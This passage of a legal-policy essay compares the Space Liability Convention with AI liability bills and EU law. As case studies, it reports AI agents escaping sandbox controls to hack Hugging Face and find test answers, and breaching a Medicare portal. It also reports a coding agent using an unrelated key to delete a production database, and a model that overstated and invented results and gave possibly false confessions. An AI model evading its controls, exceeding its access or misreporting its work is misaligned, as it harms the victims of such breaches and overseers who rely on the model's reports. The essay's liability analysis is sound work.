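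A victim that sued would depend heavily on those records, but Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so the victim would also need its own logs to show what the intruders did by other means. Claude's written summaries would be unreliable evidence because it often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. A court should rely instead on the record of commands and the target computer's responses.

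### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent deleted the data with a single call to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

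Crane's own public post is the main record of the model's role. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, adds little independent confirmation because its summary is labeled as AI-generated. Headlines quoted the agent's "confession", but a model can give a plausible but false explanation of its conduct. The same caution applies to an accident in July 2025, when an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database that its user had ordered it not to change. Fortune (2025) based its report on the user's social media posts, which included the agent's admission. In the PocketOS case, Railway's record of the deletion and Cursor's record of the agent's commands would be much stronger evidence.

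Even perfect records would not isolate a single cause, because the accident had several. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent ran into a credential problem while working in a test environment, found an access key for the cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* also attributes the loss to the cloud platform's weak safeguards and the lack of an independent backup. With a less powerful key, a confirmation step or a separate backup, PocketOS would probably have kept its data. Asking what would have happened otherwise therefore identifies four causes, the agent's action and these three missing protections, but gives no way to rank them.

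The Convention's distinction between bystanders and participants would settle part of this. PocketOS chose to use the agent, so it would have to prove fault. The car rental firms that depended on PocketOS may never have known about the agent, so they would have a better case for compensation without proof of fault.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the intruder had touched. But Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

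Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with some safeguards turned off, when they got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led to an investigation that, the next day, connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the models' behaviour.

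Proving what happened therefore took records from both companies. Hugging Face's log showed what the agents did to its servers, and OpenAI's records showed whose agents they were. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside specialists, but neither company stated the cost of the damage or mentioned compensation in its announcement.

OpenAI's records would also help a claimant who had to prove fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents go online without permission. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.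 Negligence may therefore be easier to prove after a few such incidents. But the claimant would still need the developer's internal records, which are public in this case because OpenAI published them.

A related incident in Australia shows how long a victim may wait to learn of a breach. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, after another 29 days. The agency read the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in its system on 15 September.

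The agent had read program files and settings and written a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister called the incident relatively minor, while the prime minister promised legal consequences. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports the company's apology. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that a prosecution would be very difficult because an agent cannot legally have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company behind it did. A civil claim under absolute liability would avoid that problem because Australia would only have to show that the agent caused the damage, which OpenAI largely conceded in its email. However, the compensation might cover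 little more than the cost of the investigation.

But the proposed rule might not apply to either break-in. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the agent in Australia was also internal. The Liability Convention covers attempted launches, but an internal test isn't even an attempt to release a model. A rule to cover such accidents would have to apply to anyone who runs a frontier model that can reach other people's systems, whether or not they have released it.

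### Logs, recall and dead satellites

In all of these incidents, a company still controlled the model. If the intruders at Hugging Face had been criminals running downloaded weights on their own machines, Hugging Face's log might have looked much the same, but no developer would have had matching records. The police might have seized the machines and found the model, and experts could then have tested where it came from. Otherwise, Hugging Face could have proved the break-in but might never have learned which model was involved.

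The companies could also stop the models. Anthropic closed the spies' accounts, and OpenAI shut down its prototype and restricted access to it. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot stop it in these ways. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers cannot easily recall or repair open models that turn out to have dangerous abilities.

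Logs help only if someone examines them. By October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Outsiders had found some of this activity first. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, describes how Transluce, a non-profit research lab, linked attacks on an Australian health agency and an American data website to the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Transluce also found strong evidence of hacking attempts as early as March, months before the earliest activity OpenAI had disclosed.

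A launching state may have no more control over its satellite than a developer has over published weights. Soviet controllers could not raise Cosmos 954 to a safe orbit, and nobody can steer a dead satellite. The Convention makes the launching state pay even if it lost control after the launch. The state could have prevented the damage by not launching. The same argument applies to a developer that publishes weights knowing it can't get them back.

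A dead satellite is much easier to follow than copies of a model, which leave no comparable trail. Several governments can track the satellite by radar, so the evidence does not depend on the launching state's records, and its path can be calculated from physics.

### Would a state pay for a hijacked satellite?

Article II of the Convention makes a launching state liable for damage "caused by its space object". The phrase links the damage to the object, regardless of what the state did. If a hacker steered a working satellite into a town, the satellite would still have caused the damage in the ordinary sense, so the launching state would probably have to pay. The drafters considered an excuse for acts by third parties but left it out.

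The result could depend on whom the hacker worked for. If the hacker worked for the state making the claim, the launching state would probably not be liable, under the clause on a claimant's intentional acts. If the hacker worked for some other country, the launching state would have to pay the victims and then seek the money from that country under general international law, because the Convention only divides losses among launching states.

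The launching state could reply that the hacker caused the damage. Courts often treat a stranger's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, and the Convention does not define "caused". This reply is weak if the hacker crashes the satellite, because the damage comes from its mass and speed, the dangers that led the drafters to drop the fault requirement. It is stronger if the hacker uses the satellite's radio to send false signals, because it is unclear whether the Convention covers that kind of damage.

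Misuse of an AI model partly resembles both cases. As with the false signals, the harm comes through information and depends on what the criminal chooses to do. But the danger of releasing a model also comes from its abilities, much as the danger of a satellite comes from its mass and speed. A drafter who wants releasers to pay for criminal misuse should say so expressly, because the words "caused by" would leave courts to choose between these comparisons.

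### Should a releaser pay for a criminal's use?

The best reason to make the releaser pay is that the victim may have nobody else to claim from. The spies in Anthropic's report are unlikely to compensate anyone, and many criminals are anonymous or poor. The releaser can at least test the model for dangerous abilities before deciding whether to release it. Kierans and colleagues point to the nuclear industry, where operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. They argue that AI companies should also remain responsible when others misuse their systems. But the nuclear rule, as they describe it, depends on inadequate security, so it supports liability for careless developers better than it supports absolute liability.

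The case for liability is stronger when no human chose the harmful act. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has declined to treat AI agents as independent actors. If courts take the same view, a company could not escape liability by arguing that its agent's act broke the chain of causation, as a human criminal's act might.

Responsibility could instead fall on the user. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that go beyond a user's lawful instructions, anonymous users, and teams of agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime. Krook would make users strictly liable for commonly known risks and punish those who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. This division makes sense when the authorities can find the user, but otherwise the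 victim still needs a developer or an insurer to pay.

The model's part in a crime may also be small. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and received encouraging replies. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but Chail was mentally ill and already intent on the killing. If a partial contribution were enough for liability, releasers could owe full compensation for crimes that people would have committed anyway.

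A releaser can also point out that its model helps defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company instead used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A rule that discouraged such releases would have made the investigation harder. But this benefit doesn't help a court decide whether a model caused a particular loss.

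### What if the criminal had used another model?

Releasers will often argue that the criminal would have succeeded without their model. Anthropic's report partly supports this argument. The spies relied mostly on widely available hacking tools, and Anthropic thinks other frontier models are probably open to similar misuse. But the agent worked faster than any human team could, so those tools alone would not have been a full substitute.

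Suppose an attacker has a probability $p_1$ of success with the model and $p_0$ with the best alternative. If every attack that would succeed with the alternative would also succeed with the model, the share of successful attacks that happened because of the model is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

In a hypothetical example, an attacker using the model succeeds 40% of the time, and a successful attack costs the victim $20 million. The table shows what the victim would recover, in millions of dollars, under three approaches. The first requires proof that the attack would more likely than not have failed without the model, the second awards damages in proportion to the probability that it would have failed, and the third ignores what the attacker could have done without the model.

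| Best alternative | Success with the alternative | Share due to the model | More likely than not | In proportion | Alternatives ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking tools | 10% | 75% | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| A weaker AI model | 30% | 25% | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| An equally good AI model | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The last row shows a flaw in the releaser's argument. If two developers release equally good models, each can say that the attacker would have used the other's. The victim then recovers nothing under either of the first two approaches, although three quarters of the successful attacks would not have happened if neither developer had released its model. The law could avoid this by comparing each model only with ordinary tools, not with other models covered by the same rule. The victim would then recover 15 or 20, depending on the approach.

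That solution is hard on a developer that publishes a model no better than the ones already available. Keeping the weights private would have prevented almost no harm, yet the developer would have to pay whenever a criminal chose its model. Timing also matters. In August 2026 OpenAI expected that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as the models that attacked Hugging Face. A developer that publishes such a model a year before its rivals has a much weaker excuse than one that publishes it a year after them.

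The argument that an attacker would have used another model is of little help to a developer whose agent causes an accident. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so there was no attacker who would have switched models.

### Records that would help a victim

Kierans and colleagues want frontier developers to document their testing, safety measures and discoveries of new abilities throughout development, with independent audits. They mainly want to make care or carelessness easier to prove. They cite a 1932 American case in which the court found a tugboat inadequate because it lacked a working radio receiver, even though many tugs had none. They argue that a court could likewise treat voluntary AI safety standards as evidence of reasonable practice, even if most companies ignored them.

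Absolute liability would make much of that evidence unnecessary, but the same documents could help prove causation. If a developer's tests showed that its new model could carry out a kind of break-in that earlier models could not, the developer would struggle to argue that the criminal had an equally good alternative. Developers might then be tempted to test less, so the law would have to require the tests as well as the records.

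Victims also need access to these documents. According to Kierans and colleagues, the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office obtain a developer's internal documentation but gives victims no such right. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU abandoned in 2025, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

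That presumption concerns carelessness, so the proposed rule would need a different one. A victim could first show that a company's agent was active on the victim's systems at the relevant time, and that the damage was of a kind the agent could cause. The court would then presume that the agent caused it, and the company could use its logs to prove otherwise. A company that deleted its logs would lose that chance, so companies would have a reason to keep them.

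The logs would need to show which version of the model ran, for which account, when, and what commands it sent to outside systems. The Convention gives a state a year to claim. Keeping AI logs for at least that long seems sensible too, since the Australian agency heard nothing for almost three months. Logs can contain customers' private conversations and business secrets, so a court could have an independent expert search them and hand over only the relevant parts. The law should also set a deadline for telling victims. Otherwise, a company that discovered its own agent's break-in would have a financial reason to say nothing, because victims might not claim unless they were told.

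These duties would suit companies that host models or run agents, but not a developer that only publishes weights. Such a developer has no logs of what strangers do with the weights, so it could not rebut the presumption. A criminal who runs a downloaded model would not keep records for a court either, so the victim would need other evidence, such as a seized computer, to connect the model to the attack before recovering damages from its publisher.

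## Whom AI laws and bills make liable

No AI law in the European Union or the United States appears to make a company absolutely liable for releasing a model. Legislators have restricted liability to very large disasters, defective products or certain kinds of victim, and they disagree about who should pay once a third party has modified the model. The text closest to the proposed rule is a template bill that no legislature seems to have passed.

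### Strict liability for catastrophes only

The Future of Life Institute describes the liability in its model bill on catastrophic harm as strict, although its web link to the text contains the words "absolute liability". The bill applies to developers that have used more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, gives OpenAI and Meta as examples of such developers.

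The bill defines harm as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Deaths and injuries can add up over twelve months across all of one developer's models, so ten accidents that each killed ten people would qualify. Victims of harm below the threshold keep their claims under ordinary law, but they usually have to prove negligence. The Convention has no minimum, so a launching state owes compensation even for minor damage, such as a hole in a roof.

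All frontier developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable, and they divide the cost by how much each contributed to the harm. The chain includes the developer of any model from which someone distilled the harmful one. This goes further than the Convention, since a company could owe compensation for a student model it never released, unless its contribution was too remote.

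A developer that publishes weights is liable for five years after release for any use of the model and for any model derived from it. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable, but this requirement gives the developer little protection if criminals use the model for attacks that the developer predicted from its own tests. It is unclear how this clause fits with the general one, which covers all catastrophic harm and has no end date. If the clause is an exception, open-weight developers get an easier rule than developers who host their models and can at least withdraw a dangerous one. If it adds to the general clause, the five-year limit hardly matters. The clause applies to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill doesn't define.

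Some time limit on liability makes sense for models because, while a satellite that falls after forty years is just as heavy, a five-year-old model is probably far behind the free alternatives.

The bill exempts hosting sites, resellers, universities, end users and companies that build products on a model, provided the developer does not control them. In the earlier example of a hospital that lost $300 million to a merged model, only the original lab could be liable under the bill. Because the loss is below $1 billion, the lab would owe nothing unless the attack counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The result is much like that of the first-releaser rule, except that the bill does not cover most attacks.

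Under the bill, a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The bill lists no exceptions for war, sabotage or a careless victim. But it declares frontier development an abnormally dangerous activity under the common law, so a developer would probably argue that the common law's defences apply, for example that the victim knowingly accepted the danger. The bill has no liability cap and no insurance requirement, so after the worst disasters victims could collect only what the developer owned.

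### Product liability along the supply chain

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* sets no minimum level of harm, but the victim must show that the model was defective. A court would consider whether a person could have understood and stopped the model, how well its safeguards resisted removal, and how thoroughly the developer had tested it. These factors come close to a test of whether the developer was careful, so in practice the bill is nearer to fault liability than its title suggests.

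The list of factors includes monitoring a model after release and withdrawing it if necessary, which a publisher of open weights cannot do. Under the bill, a court could therefore find almost any dangerous open-weight model defective, or it could decide that the publisher had done all it reasonably could before release.

A developer that relies on the bill's defence of substantial alteration must prove that the alteration occurred. Routine fine-tuning does not count, and neither does a change that the developer should have known its release would enable. Removing a model's refusals is a well-known use of fine-tuning, so the developer would probably struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. The defence would fit better if a stranger had merged the model with another and produced an ability that neither had before, but the developer would still have to prove what happened on the stranger's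 computer.

Distributors and deployers share the liability if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and a company that hosts a model counts as a distributor. In the hospital example, the lab, the firm that fine-tuned the model, the platform and the company that ran the agent could each be liable for the whole loss. This bill would therefore give a hosting site a reason to remove a model it knew to be defective, unlike the same institute's catastrophe bill.

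The product bill would also apply to models released before it took effect if the harm came afterwards. A company that hosts an old model could repair it or shut it down in time, but for weights published in 2024, the bill might compensate victims without making the release any safer.

Most American state legislatures had finished their regular sessions when the institute published these bills in July 2026, so their first real test will probably come in 2027. Other bills take parts of the same approach. Ramakrishnan lists the federal AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025, which would let people sue AI developers on product liability principles. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. California has already enacted AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety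 plans and report incidents, but neither requires them to compensate anyone.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), but not all of them will be on time. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had finished consulting on its bill but had not yet sent it to parliament. The new rules cover products that reach the market after the deadline, so weights published earlier remain under the old law.

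Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if nobody was careless. Recital 13, as reproduced by the legislation-monitoring site Lexaris, makes software a product whether people download it or use it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It does not count information, including mere source code, as a product. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that they are information too, because they are a file of numbers that does nothing until other software runs it. This argument seems weak because the Directive also covers intangible components, but a court may have to settle the question.

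Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use for work. The hospital in the example could recover nothing for its wrecked computers, though a patient injured during the attack could claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses the customer's money. The Convention, by contrast, covers damage to property whether an individual or a business owns it.

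The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. The exemption clearly protects a student who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby, but it is less clear whether it protects a large company that gives its weights away to attract customers for its hosting service. The space drafters' argument from benefit supports treating the student and the company differently.

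A business that builds a free model into a product is liable for the model's defects, and the model's non-commercial publisher is not. This protects victims well when a known company sells the product, but it does not help someone attacked by a criminal who runs the free model directly.

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market becomes its manufacturer. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect. According to DataGuidance, a legal research service, a system that changes substantially through its own continuous learning can also count as a new product. The rule on modifiers closely resembles making the last substantial modifier pay, and it has the same weakness when the modifier is anonymous.

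Manufacturers have defences that the Convention does not allow. For example, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. This defence could excuse the kind of unexpected behaviour that makes frontier models worrying. However, a manufacturer is still fully liable if a hacker exploits a defect in its product, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

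### How much retraining makes someone a new provider?

The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on the provider of a general-purpose model and lets regulators fine providers who neglect them. It does not compensate victims, but its definition of a provider shows where regulators would divide responsibility. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original amount is unknown and the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations.

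An amending package known as the omnibus has since delayed a core part of the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The one-third threshold comes from the guidelines, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation.

California came close to a different threshold in 2024. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A developer's duty extended to copies and derived models. Someone else took over as developer only by fine-tuning the model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Suppose the original model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train:

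| Change to the model | Operations used | EU guidelines | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing its refusals | $10^{20}$ | Modifier is not a provider | Original developer remains responsible |
| Extensive specialist training | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | Modifier is not a provider | Modifier becomes the developer if the cost exceeds $10 million |
| Very extensive further training | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ | Modifier becomes a provider | Modifier becomes the developer |

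The first row matters most for safety, because removing refusals takes very little computing power and can make a model much more dangerous. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent such changes from creating unreasonable risks. Under the EU guidelines, the person who removes the refusals takes on none of a provider's duties.

The thresholds work better for commercial products. Cursor says its own training for Composer 2 used about three times as much computing power as training the Kimi base model did. That is nine times the EU threshold, so Cursor would count as the provider of the new model.

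SB 1047 also limited the argument that a criminal could have used something else. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but other models covered by the bill did not count as alternative sources.

Only public authorities could have enforced the bill's safety duties, so victims would have gained no new right to sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the computing threshold in the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill.

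### Could better negligence law do the job?

Ramakrishnan would rather repair negligence law than replace it. One fault is that it protects people well against physical harm but seldom against purely financial or emotional harm. If a carelessly designed AI sales agent cheats a customer, the customer may have no claim against its developer. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts borrow duties from criminal law and from the law on deliberate wrongs, so that developers must take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes if a person did them.

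In another example, a model repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging anything, but the owner spends a lot investigating and improving security. American negligence law generally gives the owner no claim, so a court would have to borrow a duty from the federal computer crime statute. Hugging Face and the Australian government were in much the same position after the break-ins of 2026, and Canada had a similar problem when it claimed the cost of cleaning up after Cosmos 954.

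The second repair is a "malfunction doctrine". A victim could win without further evidence of carelessness by showing that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. In the milder version, a jury could infer negligence from the malfunction but would not have to. In the stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

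When an agent acts on its own, the stronger version would give victims much of what absolute liability offers. OpenAI would have struggled to prove reasonable care after its staff let a test continue despite an alert. The doctrine would also cover internal tests, which a rule about releases would miss. It would do much less for victims of criminals, because a model whose refusals a stranger has removed is following instructions when it writes malware on request.

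Ramakrishnan doubts that developers should be strictly liable for misuse at all. It seems unfair to make a developer pay if its model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob an online wallet, or if a university fine-tunes the model carelessly and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill mostly avoids such results, because one robbery or wrong diagnosis falls far below its threshold. The objection is stronger against the full space rule, which has no threshold.

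Strict liability could instead apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, but Ramakrishnan argues that these are hard to define. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would qualify, but it is unclear whether one that can find flaws in complicated software would, or only in simple software. Ramakrishnan thinks any line would depend on how risky each ability is and how good the reasons are for releasing a model that has it, which a negligence court would consider anyway. This is a serious problem for a developer trying to predict its liability before release, but less so for a court after a disaster, which can look at what the model did.

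American courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. They are also reluctant to call an activity abnormally dangerous once it is common, and powerful AI models may soon be common. A legislature can override both doctrines, as Ramakrishnan accepts, so they don't count against strict liability itself, but they give anyone who wants it a reason to seek a statute.

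Even with these fixes, Ramakrishnan thinks liability would be inadequate without regulation. Legislatures could at least impose extra damages on developers that fail to discover and disclose the harm they cause. Such damages would have given OpenAI a reason to find the Australian break-in sooner and report it at once. Legislatures could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent investigators.

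### Regulation first?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. A person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI model was involved, and so never sue. Election interference may injure no one in a way a court can compensate. Lawsuits can take years, and most settle before a judge explains what developers must do, whereas a regulator can require precautions before anyone gets hurt.

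Under absolute liability, courts would no longer need to decide what reasonable care is, so the shortage of precedents would matter less. But victims would still have to discover that a model was involved, and the rule would provide no remedy for harm to an election.

van der Merwe and colleagues still want liability alongside regulation. Courts can respond to unfamiliar accidents without waiting for new rules, and companies would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Liability also encourages developers to do more than regulators require. For that reason, they are wary of laws that would protect a company from lawsuits if it followed official standards. The Convention gives launching states no such protection, since a state must pay even if it licensed and inspected the launch properly.

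In space law, liability largely came before regulation, and the prospect of paying for accidents gave governments a reason to license private launches. A similar order could work for AI if states were liable. If only companies were liable, governments would not have to pay for accidents and would lack that reason to regulate, so the case for passing regulation first would be stronger.

The European Commission has, in effect, put regulation ahead of liability. It proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The office can demand information from developers and fine them. Uuk mentions reports that it has already questioned OpenAI, Anthropic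 and Meta.

The break-ins by AI agents have reopened the debate over liability. According to Stanciuc, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, although some are not yet in force. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

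Kokalari's answer does not compensate victims, because fines go to the state. But simply reviving the old directive would not bring Europe close to space law's rule of absolute liability, because the directive still based liability on fault.

### Collecting from a releaser abroad

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model that injures people in France, and a French court orders it to pay €50 million. If the developer has no assets in France, the victims must ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. They could not rely on the main worldwide treaty on enforcing foreign judgments, the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, because China had not joined it by 2025.

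The treaty would be of limited use even if China joined. One of its grounds for enforcing a judgment covers death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, which does not include erased data. That ground applies only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. Here the developer uploaded the weights in China, so the victims would need another ground, such as the developer having a branch in France that was involved in the release. Courts may also refuse to enforce punitive damages, which would weaken Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses.

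Legislators have tried to make it easier for victims to bring claims over foreign products. Under the EU's Directive, victims of a foreign manufacturer's product can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is no such party, a distributor that fails to name its supplier within a month can be liable. The distributor rule resembles the French proposal of the 1960s to make the lender of a launch site pay if it could not identify the borrower. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. The agent would make it easier to start a lawsuit but would not have to pay the damages.

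These measures depend on the developer wanting to do business in the country. A government can bar a company from selling access until it has an insured local representative, but the government has much less influence over a developer that publishes weights for free on a foreign website.

Tran looks to treaties on other hazards for solutions but does not propose a particular scheme for AI. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, victims of a large accident can count on at least €1.5 billion, made up of at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its state and €300 million from the member states together. They bring their claims in the country where the accident happened. Tran adds that no nuclear liability convention excuses an operator because terrorists caused the accident, which makes these treaties a useful precedent for compensating the victims of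 criminals.

The precedent is weaker on who should pay. A nuclear operator is a large company with a fixed plant, whereas the last company to adapt an AI model may be a start-up in a poor country. If every claim went to that company, victims would often recover very little. Sending every claim to the original developer instead has the drawbacks of the first-releaser rule. Germany and Austria objected to channelling even for nuclear power, because it protects other parties that were at fault.

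Tran also describes international schemes from the COVID-19 pandemic that let people injured by a vaccine receive compensation without proving fault, even in countries with weak courts. A similar fund for AI would spare victims from having to enforce a judgment abroad. But governments backed the vaccine schemes because they badly wanted people vaccinated, so Tran's doubts about using public money for AI harm remain.

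### Would any government accept the bill?

No government appears to have offered to compensate foreigners for harm caused by models released from its territory. A treaty that made states pay would make enforcement easier, but the United States and China would need to join, because their companies build most frontier models. Tran expects their rivalry to make agreement difficult, because each would distrust the other and might prefer to leave the risk with foreign victims.

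The space powers accepted liability before they faced any serious claims, but after the break-ins of 2026, governments considering an AI treaty would expect claims from the start. A country with no frontier developers would have good reason to sign, because it could receive compensation and would rarely owe any.

A government might more readily accept a limited promise, such as guaranteeing payment of claims above a developer's insurance for models the government had licensed. This would resemble the American arrangement for rocket launches. It would exclude derived models whose makers are anonymous, and victims of those models most need another source of money.

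The AI texts all differ from the Convention in at least one basic respect. None makes a state pay, and those that would give victims a right to compensation require either a catastrophe or a defect:

| Text and status in early December 2026 | Who is liable | Standard | Minimum harm | Main ways to avoid liability | After someone changes the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability Convention, in force | Launching states, jointly | Absolute for damage on the ground or to aircraft; fault for damage to other space objects | None | Gross negligence or intent by the claimant | No rule on alteration; parts still belong to the original object |
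| Catastrophe bill, model text only | Frontier developers in the chain, jointly | Strict | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant infrastructure disruption or over $1 billion in property damage | Contribution too remote; for open weights, possibly unforeseeable harm or harm after five years | Original developer remains liable |
| Product liability bill, model text only | Developers, distributors and deployers, jointly | Defect | None | No defect; substantial alteration by someone else | Original developer remains liable unless it proves an unforeseeable alteration that caused the harm |
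| EU Product Liability Directive, national laws due 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer, with importers and others as alternatives | Defect, without proof of fault | None, but only individuals can claim | Non-commercial open source; a defect nobody could have discovered | Substantial modifier becomes the manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, partly in application | Provider, which pays fines and not compensation | Breach of the Act's duties | None | Compliance | Modifier becomes a provider above one third of the original computing power |
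| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developer, in actions by public authorities | Reasonable care | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Reasonable care; information available elsewhere | Modifier takes over at $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and over $10 million |
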